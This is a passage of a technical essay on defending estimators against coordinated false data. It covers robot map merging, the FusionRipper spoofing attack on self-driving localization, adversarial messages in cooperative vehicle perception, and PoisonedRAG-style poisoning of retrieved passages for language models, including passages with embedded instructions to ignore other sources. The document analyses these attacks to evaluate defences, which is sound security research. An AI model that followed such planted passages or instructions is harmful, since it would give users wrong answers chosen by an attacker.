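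These results all come from simulations with one arrangement of outliers, chosen by the people who designed RANSAC+. They are good evidence against the methods that failed, since one bad case is enough to disprove a claim of robustness, but weaker evidence for the methods that survived. A plane of outliers at right angles to the true surface is easy to distinguish from it, and an adversary could choose an arrangement that is harder to detect.

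### False places that support one another

A robot that explores an unknown building tracks its own motion, and small errors build up until the two ends of a loop no longer meet on its map. If it recognizes a place it has visited, it can correct the drift. Two robots that recognize the same place can join their maps. Engineers call the whole task simultaneous localization and mapping.

Places that look alike cause false matches, a problem known as perceptual aliasing. Suppose one robot drives down a corridor on the second floor and another drives down an identical corridor on the third. The software may match each door on the second floor to the corresponding door on the third. All of these matches imply the same wrong offset between the two maps, so they appear to confirm one another even though nobody planned them.

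Mangelson, Dominic and colleagues (2018), in *Pairwise Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Multi-robot Map Merging*, developed a widely cited way to choose among such matches. It works as follows:

1. Take two proposed matches between the robots' maps and trace a loop: cross from the first map to the second at one match, follow the second robot's path to the other match, cross back, and return along the first robot's path.
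2. If both matches are right, the loop ends where it began, apart from noise. Accept the pair as consistent if the gap is no larger than noise would explain.
3. Draw a graph with one point for each match and a line between every consistent pair.
4. Keep the largest group of points in which every two are joined, and discard the other matches.

A group of this kind is called a clique, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. A fast approximate search still found a group of the maximum size in 98.97% of 100,000 small simulated problems. The method is stricter than RANSAC. A single match is enough to fix the offset between two maps, so k = 1, and RANSAC checks only whether the other matches agree with that one, not whether they agree with each other.

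Mangelson and colleagues compared their pairwise method with RANSAC on 81 versions of a simulated city, each with 15 true matches, 90 random false ones, and two groups of five mutually consistent false matches. The pairwise method accepted 99.7% of the true matches and 0.1% of the false ones. RANSAC, at the better of two settings, accepted 99.8% and 0.6%. That is less than one false match per map on average, but it was enough to raise the mean squared position error to 5.7 square metres, compared with 0.28 for the pairwise method.

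The researchers also used recordings that a wheeled robot had made on a university campus in two sessions about two weeks apart. To make the problem harder, they removed most of the correct matches, which left ten correct and 98 labelled as false. The pairwise method kept all ten and three of the 98, which the researchers checked and found to be correct matches with the wrong label. RANSAC kept the ten and at least six labelled as false, and its map was inconsistent.

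False matches outnumbered true ones by almost seven to one in the simulated city, but the true matches still formed the largest group, with 15 members against five in the largest false group. Mangelson and colleagues say they assume that the recognition system is not biased towards wrong matches, so that the correct group grows faster than any false one as matches accumulate. An adversary would try to create that bias. If 16 false matches had all implied the same offset, the method would have chosen them over the 15 true ones.

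Forsgren, Vasudevan and colleagues (2023), in *Group-$k$ consistent measurement set maximization via maximum clique over k-Uniform hypergraphs*, extend the consistency check from pairs to larger groups. This can catch matches that agree in pairs but not all together. It cannot catch matches that share the same wrong offset, because those agree in groups of any size.

There is some evidence that repetitive surroundings can cause catastrophic failure in practice, even with the pairwise check in place. *Wi-Closure* (Wang, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 paper by Ikram and others on adversarial attacks against visual mapping as a demonstration of this. Its own remedy adds a different kind of evidence. Each robot measures the direction and distance of the other from its radio signals, and the software then considers only the matches that these measurements make plausible.

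Wang and colleagues tested this with two real robots in an unfinished 25-by-23-metre room with identical pillars. A standard mapping program's estimate of the robots' paths was off by 17.6 metres. With the radio check, the error fell to 1.9 metres. Four radio measurements cut the candidate matches from 1,848 to 119, of which 115 were correct. The radio measurements also contained outliers, because the signals bounce off walls and arrive from several directions. The same pairwise method picked out the three direct paths from among 17 reflections, which worked because the reflections were inconsistent with one another.

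The size of the improvement depends partly on how the standard program was set up. Its settings were tuned for outdoor driving data, and in a separate simulation the researchers deliberately gave it poor settings, reasoning that good ones seldom transfer to a new place. In that simulation, the check also threw out 1,913 of 5,544 correct candidates. The experiment with real robots in a real room had no attacker, and the radio measurements served as a trusted reference because nobody tried to falsify them.

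### When the filter rejects the correct sensor

A self-driving car has several ways to tell where it is. A satellite receiver gives a position directly. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, gives one when software matches its scans to a stored map. Motion sensors track how the car has moved in between. Most designs combine these sources with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and of its own uncertainty. For a single coordinate, each new reading z changes the estimate x̂ as follows:

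$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x + \frac{v}{v+u}\,(z-\hat x)$$

Here v is the variance of the filter's estimate and u is the variance of the reading. An uncertain filter moves a long way towards a precise reading, and a confident filter barely moves towards a vague one. To guard against gross errors, many filters discard a reading if

$$\frac{(z-\hat x)^2}{v+u} > 3.841$$

which happens to about 5% of honest readings when the variances are right.

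This test can fail because it compares each reading with the filter's current estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the estimate and every reading have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and false satellite positions have already pushed the estimate one metre to the left of the true position. A correct lidar reading now lies one metre from the estimate and scores 50, so the filter discards it. A false satellite reading 1.2 metres to the left of the true position lies only 0.2 metres from the estimate and scores 2, so the filter accepts it and moves another 0.1 metres to the left. The deletion rule threw out good points from Fischler and Bolles's seven for the same reason, since it measured residuals from a fit that the outlier had already distorted.

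Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in the filter from Baidu's Apollo, a driving system that already ran self-driving taxis in China. Apollo's satellite receiver supplies one position a second and its lidar supplies five, so an attacker who controls only the satellite signal controls one position reading in six, well below half.

False satellite positions alone are usually not enough to push a car off the road when the filter also uses lidar. Shen and colleagues searched for the false positions that would most distort the filter's estimate over ten seconds. In noise-free simulated data, the estimate never moved by more than 7.6 centimetres, because the lidar corrected each error before the next satellite reading arrived. In a recorded drive, the error stayed below 0.895 metres, the shift needed to put the car off a local road, in 76% of the ten-second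 windows. But it passed two metres in 14% of them. In those windows the error grew exponentially, and the researchers found from the logs that the filter had begun to reject the lidar readings as outliers. They call this the take-over effect.

The vulnerable windows coincided with periods when the uncertainty estimates of both the filter and the lidar were high. This is because, in the update formula, a large v moves the filter further towards each false satellite position, and a large lidar variance weakens the correction that follows. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching create such periods, which is why none appeared in the noise-free data.

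Their attack, FusionRipper, exploits this. It assumes an attacker who can follow the victim's car, track its position precisely, and transmit false satellite signals. The attacker cannot see the filter's uncertainty, so they start with a modest false offset, wait until the car's movement reveals a vulnerable period, and then increase the offset.

Shen and colleagues evaluated it on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a Korean research dataset. The Korean recordings lacked the map that the lidar software needs, so the researchers used the true position as the lidar's output, and the filter still drifted away from it. An attack succeeded if it moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road or into the opposite lane. The figures below are success rates for attacks that could last up to two minutes, except in the second row.

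| Test | Off the road | Into the opposite lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six drives, best settings for each, lowest result | 97% | 91.3% |
| Five drives, settings chosen on other drives, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Apollo drive, best settings | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Apollo drive, with the car's steering response included | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Apollo drive, constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Apollo drive, growing offset from the start | 10.1% | 5.0% |
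| Apollo drive, random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's abstract leads with the result in the first row, but that result uses settings picked for each drive after the fact, which an attacker could not know. The second row is a fairer estimate, though it still assumes the attacker has been able to practise on cars of the same model. The lower rows suggest that the attack works because of its timing, since random false positions hardly ever succeeded.

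The attack also reached a 100% success rate against two other publicly available filters. That result is weaker evidence of the attack's strength than it seems, because those filters were off by more than a metre in normal use and random false positions also defeated them most of the time.

The main evidence comes from replayed data. Recorded sensor readings do not change when the car steers the wrong way, so Shen and colleagues calculated how the car would have responded and adjusted the lidar and motion readings to match. They also ran the complete Apollo software in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The rest of the system did not catch the error in either run, but these two runs do not establish a success rate. Nobody transmitted a false signal to a real car, because of the cost and legal restrictions, although other researchers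 have misled satellite receivers on phones, ships and cars. Nobody tested whether a following car can track its victim well enough, either. When the researchers tripled the expected errors in the false positions and their reported uncertainty, the success rates on the Apollo drive fell to 84.3% and 74.2%. They could not examine the filters of other companies, such as Waymo, because those filters are not public.

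If the car took the median of the six positions it receives each second, after correcting for its own motion, the result would always stay within the range of the five lidar positions, whatever the satellite position was. But all five come from the same sensor and the same map, so rain or an outdated map may make them all wrong together, and the median would then override a correct satellite position. Counting them as five independent sources would repeat the mistake of counting copied reports. The filter relies on stated uncertainty to try to avoid this problem, and FusionRipper exploits that reliance.

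Shen and colleagues discuss several defences. Receivers can check for signs of false signals, such as unusual power or an unexpected direction of arrival, but more advanced transmitters can evade some of these checks. Cryptographic signatures on satellite signals would prevent fabrication, but an attacker could still record and replay genuine signals. Adding signatures would also require changes to both satellites and receivers. Better lidar positioning would shorten the vulnerable periods, but Shen and colleagues could not say when it might arrive.

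The defence they consider most practical in the short term is an independent check from a camera that detects lane markings. A car that drifts off the road or into the opposite lane has to cross a line, which the camera can detect even when the filter's position estimate is wrong. Many ordinary cars already had such cameras, but the Apollo release current at the time used lane detection only to calibrate its camera, and Autoware, another driving system, did not use it at all. A follow-up paper, *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), develops this defence and describes FusionRipper as the only attack its authors knew of that could defeat this kind of combined positioning. Lane detection gives the car's position only within the current lane, so it can reveal that the filter's estimate is wrong but cannot replace that estimate with a position on the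 map.

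## Experiments on vehicles that share what they perceive

A car's sensors cannot see through a parked lorry or around a corner. In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles share sensor information so that each can detect objects hidden from it. Sending raw sensor data takes a lot of bandwidth, while sending only lists of detected objects leaves out detail. Most research systems send feature maps, which fall between the two. A feature map is a grid of numbers that a neural network computes from a laser scan. The receiving vehicle, called the ego vehicle, combines these maps with its own, and the rest of the network turns the combined map into boxes around objects.

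One altered map can corrupt the whole result, because the network mixes the maps before anything checks them. All the vehicles usually run the same network, so an attacker who controls one of them can calculate which small changes to its map will cause the most errors in the ego vehicle's output. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measured the damage in a simulation with one attacker among five teammates, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.5. The ego vehicle scored 81.3 with five honest teammates, but with the attacker's map included it scored 39.7, well below the 63.5 it scored on its own.

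### Sampling teammates

ROBOSAC, a defence by Li and colleagues, adapts RANSAC to this problem. Each observation is a teammate's message, and w is the share of honest teammates.

1. Detect objects using the ego vehicle's own sensors alone.
2. Draw k teammates at random and detect objects again with their maps included.
3. Match the boxes in the two results and measure how well they overlap. If the difference is within a tolerance, accept the shared result and stop.
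4. Otherwise, draw again. If the budget of N draws runs out, use the result from step 1.

Unlike in RANSAC, k is a matter of choice, because a single teammate is enough to produce a result. A larger group covers more of the road but is more likely to include an attacker. Li and colleagues therefore use the standard iteration formula in two ways, to find the draws needed for a given group size and the largest group affordable with a given number of draws:

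$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1-w^k)}\right\rceil \qquad\qquad k=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln\!\left(1-(1-s)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln w}\right\rfloor$$

When 20% of teammates are attackers, a vehicle must allow for up to 12 random draws of five teammates to have a 99% chance (s = 0.99) of finding a group with no attackers. When 10% are attackers and the vehicle is limited to five draws, it can use groups of four with the same s.

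The ROBOSAC experiments used one scene from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset of vehicles at the same intersection. The scene has 100 frames and six vehicles. The attackers used three standard methods (projected gradient descent, the basic iterative method and the Carlini–Wagner attack), which all use the network's gradients to find harmful changes. The table shows the results for one attacker among five teammates and groups of three.

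| Setting | Average precision | Frames in which the search succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three honest teammates, no attacker | 78.0 | – |
| ROBOSAC, up to 7 draws | 77.3 | 100% |
| ROBOSAC, up to 5 draws | 76.6 | 96% |
| ROBOSAC, up to 3 draws | 74.8 | 77% |
| ROBOSAC, 1 draw | 69.8 | 45% |
| Ego vehicle alone | 63.5 | – |
| All teammates, no defence | 39.7 | – |

Even a single draw works better than working alone, because a vehicle whose search fails loses only the benefit of sharing. ROBOSAC also works without advance knowledge of the attack. A network trained to resist projected gradient descent scored 75.6 against that attack but only 43.2 against Carlini–Wagner, while ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 respectively.

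The dataset has five frames a second, so each frame allows 200 milliseconds for processing. Detection takes 17 milliseconds with the vehicle's own data and 27 with a group's, and Li and colleagues conclude that up to seven draws fit. But seven draws plus the vehicle's own detection take 206 milliseconds, so only six fit. If the same vehicles travel together, the search is needed only at the start, and the system runs at 36.8 frames a second instead of 14.2.

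Comparing each result with the previous frame's output instead of the vehicle's own view raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames a second but cut the success rate from 98% to 85%. It also weakens the check, since a false object accepted in one frame becomes part of the reference for the next.

These results come from one simulated scene. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications and found that evaluation in this field still relies mainly on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

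### Checking the budget by exact counting

The iteration formula assumes sampling with replacement, which is a poor approximation for small teams. With one attacker among five teammates and groups of four, it gives a 0.8⁴ = 0.41 chance of drawing a clean group, so nine draws should be enough to find one with probability 0.99. But only one of the five possible groups excludes the attacker, so the true chance per draw is 0.2, and nine draws succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.87. Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.89.

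With two attackers, only one in ten of the possible groups of three contains no attacker. The 19 draws given by the formula should therefore find such a group 86% of the time, and the measured rate was also 86%. The average number of draws also matches the value from exact counting.

| Attackers among five | Group size k | Budget N | Success, exact | Success, measured | Average draws, formula | Average draws, exact | Average draws, measured |
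| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 8.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.73 |

The figures support this explanation, since the two lowest success rates occur where exact counting predicts them. Those two cases would need 21 and 44 draws to reach a success rate of 0.99. Li and colleagues do not offer this explanation themselves and report only that the vehicle mostly reaches agreement within the theoretical budget.

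Avoiding repeated draws would be a better remedy than a larger budget. The longest searches in these two cases took 19 and 39 draws, although only five and ten different groups exist, so the program must have redrawn groups it had already rejected. With a record of rejected groups, it would have needed at most five and ten draws. Checking the five teammates one at a time would take only five checks. Li and colleagues reject that approach because it does not scale to large teams, but for a team of five it would take less computation than either budget allows.

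### When the number of attackers is unknown

A vehicle that arrives at a junction does not know how many of its teammates are attackers. Li and colleagues' probing method starts with all five teammates and checks whether the result with them agrees with the vehicle's own. If it does, the search ends. If not, the method tries a group of four, then three, two and one, until a group passes.

If a group of three passes, there are at most two attackers. There may be only one, since the earlier group of four may have happened to include it. The program therefore keeps trying groups of four until it reaches the formula's limit on draws for that size. It spreads these draws over several frames, up to five per frame, and assumes that the share of attackers stays the same throughout.

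Probing was right in nine of ten runs with one attacker, nine of ten with two, and all ten runs with zero, three, four or five. The misses are consistent with budgets that succeed only 87% and 86% of the time, though ten runs per setting are too few to confirm this. With five attackers, probing took 77 draws, the sum of the budgets for all the group sizes.

### Why a majority of attackers can lose

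ROBOSAC found an honest teammate in every frame even when four of the five teammates were attackers. This is consistent with the theory of false majorities, because ROBOSAC compares each group of teammates with a trusted reference, the vehicle's own view, rather than counting how many teammates agree with one another. Four attackers who send the same false picture therefore gain no advantage from agreeing if that picture contradicts what the vehicle can see.

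The search is slower when attackers are the majority. The 21 draws budgeted for four attackers would take 584 milliseconds, or almost three frames. With seven draws, the search would succeed in 79% of frames, and in the rest the vehicle would have to rely on its own sensors.

However, the vehicle's own view is a limited reference. Vehicles share what they perceive to learn about objects they cannot see themselves, so a useful shared result has to differ from the vehicle's own. The tolerance has to allow for such differences, and an attacker can try to insert a false object that stays within it.

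### Faster searches and learned detectors

Two later defences also use the ego vehicle's own data as the reference but look for attackers in different ways. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) splits the teammates into two groups and compares each group's result with the vehicle's own. It accepts every member of a group that passes. If a group fails, it splits that group and repeats the check until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest teammates. The vehicle does not need to know how many attackers there are.

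With five teammates, of whom one, two, three or four were attackers, CP-uniGuard needed on average 4.79, 6.60, 7.59 and 8.00 checks. ROBOSAC, which was given the share of attackers, needed 4.89, 10.36, 8.29 and 4.73. CP-uniGuard therefore needed more checks than ROBOSAC with four attackers, although its paper states that it needs fewer at every attack ratio. Checking teammates one at a time would take five checks. Splitting teammates into groups saves a substantial number of checks only when the team is large and attackers are few.

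The paper also bounds the chance of misclassifying a vehicle by (α + β)m⌈log₂ n⌉, where α and β are the two error rates of a single check, m is the number of attackers and n is the number of vehicles. It states that the risk stays below about 2% for 100 vehicles and ten attackers if α + β is under 0.01. But the formula gives 70% at α + β = 0.01, so the bound guarantees very little at that value.

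On V2X-Sim, CP-uniGuard reached an average precision of 80.4 against projected gradient descent, and ROBOSAC reached 77.9. The ROBOSAC score is identical to one Li and colleagues had already published. Their test allowed larger perturbations and combined the maps differently, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The gap was wider on DAIR-V2X, a dataset of real recordings, where CP-uniGuard scored 58.3 and ROBOSAC scored 42.2. The score on that dataset was 36.6 with no defence and 59.4 with no attack.

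*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) identifies attackers without running detection repeatedly. It subtracts each teammate's feature map from the ego vehicle's and passes the difference to a classifier trained to recognize attacks. It ran at a median of 70 frames a second, compared with 21 for ROBOSAC. With one attacker and moderate perturbations, it scored an average of 71.9 over three attack types, compared with 62.2 for ROBOSAC and 25.2 with no defence.

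The classifier is weaker against small or unfamiliar changes. At the smallest perturbation size tested, it caught about 99% of attacks by the three strongest methods but only 57% of those by a simpler one-step method. When the researchers left the one-step method out of the training data, the detection rate for its attacks fell to 29%. These were among the weakest attacks in the set, so missing them may do less harm. The researchers say they did not consider adversaries who optimize their messages to evade the detector.

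### Objects the vehicle cannot see

CP-uniGuard's published score averages agreement over the boxes that the ego vehicle detected by itself, so an extra box in the shared result does not lower the score. The score therefore does not distinguish between an honest message that adds a real pedestrian, hidden from the ego vehicle by a parked van, and a message that adds a forged pedestrian in the same place.

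In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against forged and removed objects in simulated scenarios with three to five vehicles. The attacker controlled one legitimate vehicle, knew the shared network and received the other vehicles' messages. The table gives each defence's success rate, in percent. CP-Guard is an earlier version of CP-uniGuard.

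| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude perturbation of the whole map | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forged object | 12.0 | 18.1 | 83.5 |
| Removed object | 14.2 | 21.4 | 90.1 |
| Errors aimed at the victim's blind areas | 23.0 | 37.0 | 90.5 |
| Forged object, adaptive placement | 14.8 | 17.2 | 32.0 |
| Removed object, adaptive placement | 12.2 | 21.3 | 78.2 |

ROBOSAC stopped every crude attack, the kind used in its own evaluation, but only about one in eight attacks that forged an object. A crude attack fills the scene with errors, many of them in areas the ego vehicle can see for itself, while a forged object changes only one detail.

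CAD did much better because it uses more evidence. Vehicles exchange maps that mark each patch of ground as free, occupied or unknown, so another vehicle with a clear view can contradict a forgery that the ego vehicle cannot check. But the maps also show an attacker which places no vehicle can see. Tao and colleagues' adaptive attack uses the maps to predict where and when none of them will contradict a forgery, and it cut CAD's success rate against forged objects from 83.5% to 32.0%. Adaptive placement made little difference against ROBOSAC, which already missed most of the simpler forgeries.

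The attack works only where the honest vehicles' combined view has gaps. Keeping a false object in place also makes it easier to detect. When the adaptive forgery lasted three more frames, success rates rose to 63.2% for CAD and 37.0% for a multi-frame version of ROBOSAC.

CAD relies on agreement among the other vehicles in places the ego vehicle cannot see, so it has no trusted reference there. If three teammates can see a hidden corner and two of them are attackers, the false report has the majority. If only one teammate can see it, there is no other report to check against. Hu and colleagues list attackers who coordinate on false objects in a blind spot as a weakness of CP-uniGuard, but they did not test such an attack. Tao and colleagues define their attack for a single malicious vehicle, so their results do not show how much worse the problem becomes when several vehicles make the same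 false report.

### Shifts within the tolerance

Attacks on blind spots often involve distant objects, which have little effect on how a car drives. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied small changes to nearby objects that the ego vehicle can see. Their attacker controls one vehicle and knows the perception network, but not the software that tracks objects and plans the route. The attacker makes a real car appear up to half a metre from its true position.

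A small shift in a car's reported position is hard to catch. If a car four metres long and two metres wide appears half a metre to one side, the true and false boxes have an IoU of 0.6, so a matching program still treats them as the same car. If the vehicle detects ten objects, one such shift lowers CP-uniGuard's agreement score by at most 0.04. The false box also covers only two square metres of ground that the car does not occupy, which is below CAD's alarm threshold of about 2.7.

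Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that an attack with subtle effects on the output might get past ROBOSAC, though they knew of none. Zhang and colleagues report that five existing defences, including ROBOSAC and CAD, detected fewer than 13% of their attacks. In single-frame tests on three fusion networks, they aimed to shift a detected box by 0.5 to 2 metres. The box ended up close to the intended position in 75% to 94% of cases.

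A half-metre error in one frame rarely matters, but a car that appears slightly closer in each successive frame seems to be changing lanes, and the ego vehicle's software predicts that the movement will continue. In a driving simulator that responded to the ego vehicle's actions, the attack caused unnecessary braking in nine of 12 scenarios. When the attack instead made an approaching car seem to move away, the risk of collision rose in four of ten scenarios. The samples are small, but the experiments measured the effect on the vehicle's driving as well as on its detections.

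Zhang and colleagues' own defence checks individual objects instead of whole scenes. It selects objects that could affect the vehicle's planned path and looks for disagreement between the shared detection and the vehicle's own. Where they differ, it compares the teammates' feature maps around that object only. Shifting an object alters less than 0.3% of the map, so a score for the entire scene barely changes, but the change stands out in a small area. The defence detected 58% to 84% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. An attacker could use weaker changes to avoid detection, but those would move the object less reliably.

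### When the reference is wrong

All these methods depend on the ego vehicle's sensors. If dirt covers the laser scanner or an attacker interferes with it, data from honest teammates will conflict with the vehicle's own, and the method may exclude them as attackers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for CP-uniGuard and propose monitoring sensor health and comparing the laser scanner's data with a camera's. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops the assumption that the vehicle can trust its own data. The attacker may control any vehicle's feature map, including the ego vehicle's, but has too small a budget to compromise them all.

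## Experiments on retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches passages for a question and gives them to a language model with an instruction to answer from them. This helps with facts that are too recent or too obscure for the model to know, but whoever supplies the passages can change the answer. In PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then writes passages that state the wrong answer as fact and resemble the question closely enough for the search step to pick them. The attacker needs only to add these passages to the collection and does not alter the model, the search software or the user's question.

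Each of the n retrieved passages is an observation, and planted passages that state the same wrong answer are consistent false observations. RANSAC would easily tolerate one false observation in ten, but a language model that reads ten passages together is often misled by one, because it isn't required to count how many passages support each answer. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) put one PoisonedRAG passage among ten, and three undefended models gave the attacker's answer to 32–61% of questions, depending on model and dataset.

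### How much false evidence it takes

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measures how a model's answers get worse as more of its evidence becomes false. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory, and it received three passages per question. After retrieval, a program edited some passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The fooled rate is the share of questions that the model got wrong or declined to answer after the edits, among those it answered correctly with clean passages.

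| Passages corrupted | Fooled rate | 95% interval | Runs that repeated a false value | Runs that declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0–1.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model usually stopped giving the right answer without repeating the false one, so the "fooled rate" is not the rate at which it accepted the false passages. That is enough for an attacker who wants to suppress the right answer, but not for one who wants the model to give a particular wrong answer.

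The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages and 77.6% with clean passages. When it received three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs rather than answer from its own knowledge, because its instructions told it to use only the passages.

The intervals are wide because the test has only 37 distinct questions. The program could edit only passages that contained a suitable name, number or verb, so the rows cover different mixes of questions, which may explain part of the rise. The program also did not coordinate its edits, and in an earlier run it put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". Fasolino notes that an attacker who used a model to write consistent passages would remove such clues.

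Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested five models, some of them much stronger, on 700 multiple-choice exam questions. Each question had one clean document and 12 corrupted versions, meant to represent ordinary errors in a knowledge base rather than an attack. They restricted retrieval to one kind of document at a time, or allowed all of them. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the column for false documents averages three levels of severity.

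| Model | No documents | Clean documents | Documents that state a wrong answer | All kinds mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

Every model did worse with false documents than with none. Knowing the subject gave little protection, since Qwen3-32B beat Claude Opus 4.6 without documents but did far worse than Opus with false ones. The collection holds one document of each kind per question, so a model given false documents had at most one document about the question, and that document was wrong.

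The mixed results are less reassuring than they look, because true evidence may have been in the majority even though about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted. Only six of the 13 versions of each document state a wrong answer. Three others have altered numbers but keep the right answer, and three consist of supposedly uninformative filler. The filler must usually reveal the answer, because Llama 3.1 8B averaged 94% with it and 42% with no documents. Yang and colleagues did not vary the share of false passages among those retrieved, so their results do not show where each model starts to fail.

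### One answer per passage

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps each retrieved passage from affecting how the model reads the others. It asks the model the question once for each passage, showing it only that passage, and then combines the answers. One version takes a vote on the keywords in the answers, and another combines the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

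Isolating documents, so that the model reads each one in a separate prompt, makes them behave more like points in a plane. A false passage then controls only its own answer, even if it contains an instruction to ignore all other sources. Xiang and colleagues prove that the combined answer stays accurate, even if the attacker knows the defence, as long as the number of false passages is below a given bound. As with the breakdown point, the proof cannot establish that a particular search will return fewer false passages than the bound.

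The method is slow because it needs a separate answer for every passage. Quan and colleagues measured about 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.5 for an undefended system. The method also discards most of what the passages contain, and the few keywords it keeps are enough for a short answer such as "medulla oblongata" but not for a biography.

### The largest set without a contradiction

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the isolated answers only to decide which passages to keep:

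1. Have the model answer from each passage alone. Drop any passage from which it answers "I don't know".
2. Run a model trained to recognize contradictions on every pair of answers, and link the passages whose answers contradict each other.
3. Find the largest set of passages with no links between them.
4. If several sets are equally large, take the one whose passages rank higher in the search results.
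5. Give the model the full text of the passages in that set and ask the question again.

This is Mangelson and colleagues' map-merging method with the links reversed, since their links join observations that agree. Twenty passages have about a million subsets, which a program can check in milliseconds.

Suppose the contradiction detector makes no mistakes, so that honest passages never contradict each other and always contradict false ones. A set without contradictions then cannot contain both honest and false passages. If fewer than half of all passages are false, the largest such set consists of all the honest passages.

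The theorem that allows for detector errors applies only when at most one fifth of the passages are false. It shows that the chance of keeping a false passage becomes very small as n grows, if the errors are rare and independent. For example, with 20 passages, four of them false, the theorem can allow the detector to report a contradiction in up to 1.6% of honest pairs and to miss up to about 25% of the contradictions between honest and false passages. The first limit becomes stricter as the number of honest passages grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used has an accuracy of about 91% on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests have three possible labels, so these figures can't be converted directly into the two error rates, but they do not suggest errors as rare as 1.6%.

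The independence assumption is also doubtful under attack, because an attacker who words one false passage so that the detector misses its contradiction with an honest passage can reuse the wording. Simulations by Shen and colleagues, which kept the errors independent, gave more encouraging results than the theorem. The simulated detector raised false alarms on 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. Even so, the largest set almost never included a false passage until about three of ten passages, or seven of 20, were false.

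In their main experiments, one of ten passages contained a hidden instruction. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) and its score from 0 to 100 for written biographies.

| Method | Questions, no attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked last | Biographies, no attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked last |
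| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, and its advantage over RobustRAG is largest for biographies, which keywords summarize poorly. The method depends on the attacker's answer contradicting the others. Shen and colleagues argue that it will, because an attacker who wants to promote a product must make the model say something that the honest passages do not. But a recommendation for one car does not contradict a recommendation for another, so a contradiction detector could reasonably find no conflict between them. Their tests do not include product recommendations.

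### Search rank as a sign of reliability

The tie-break in ReliabilityRAG treats a high position in the search results as weak evidence that a page is trustworthy. Shen and colleagues reason that search engine companies have fought ranking manipulation for more than two decades, so an attacker can more easily place a page at position 50 than at position 1.

Rank matters more in the second method, which uses sampling to handle longer lists. It draws N small groups of k passages, favoring higher-ranked ones. The model answers from each group, and the method applies the contradiction test to those answers. In the experiments, n was 50, k was 2 and N was 20, and each passage had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. If false passages make up a share η of the total weight, a group contains none of them with probability (1 − η)<sup>k</sup>.

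The accompanying theorem applies only when this probability exceeds the share of clean groups that the final step requires. With η = 0.1 and k = 2, the probability is 0.81. If the contradiction detector is perfect and the final step works whenever at least half the groups are clean, 20 groups are enough for it to succeed with probability at least 97.9%. With an imperfect detector, the earlier theorem requires at least 80% clean groups. That leaves a margin of only one percentage point, so the same formula requires about 19,000 groups for the same probability of success.

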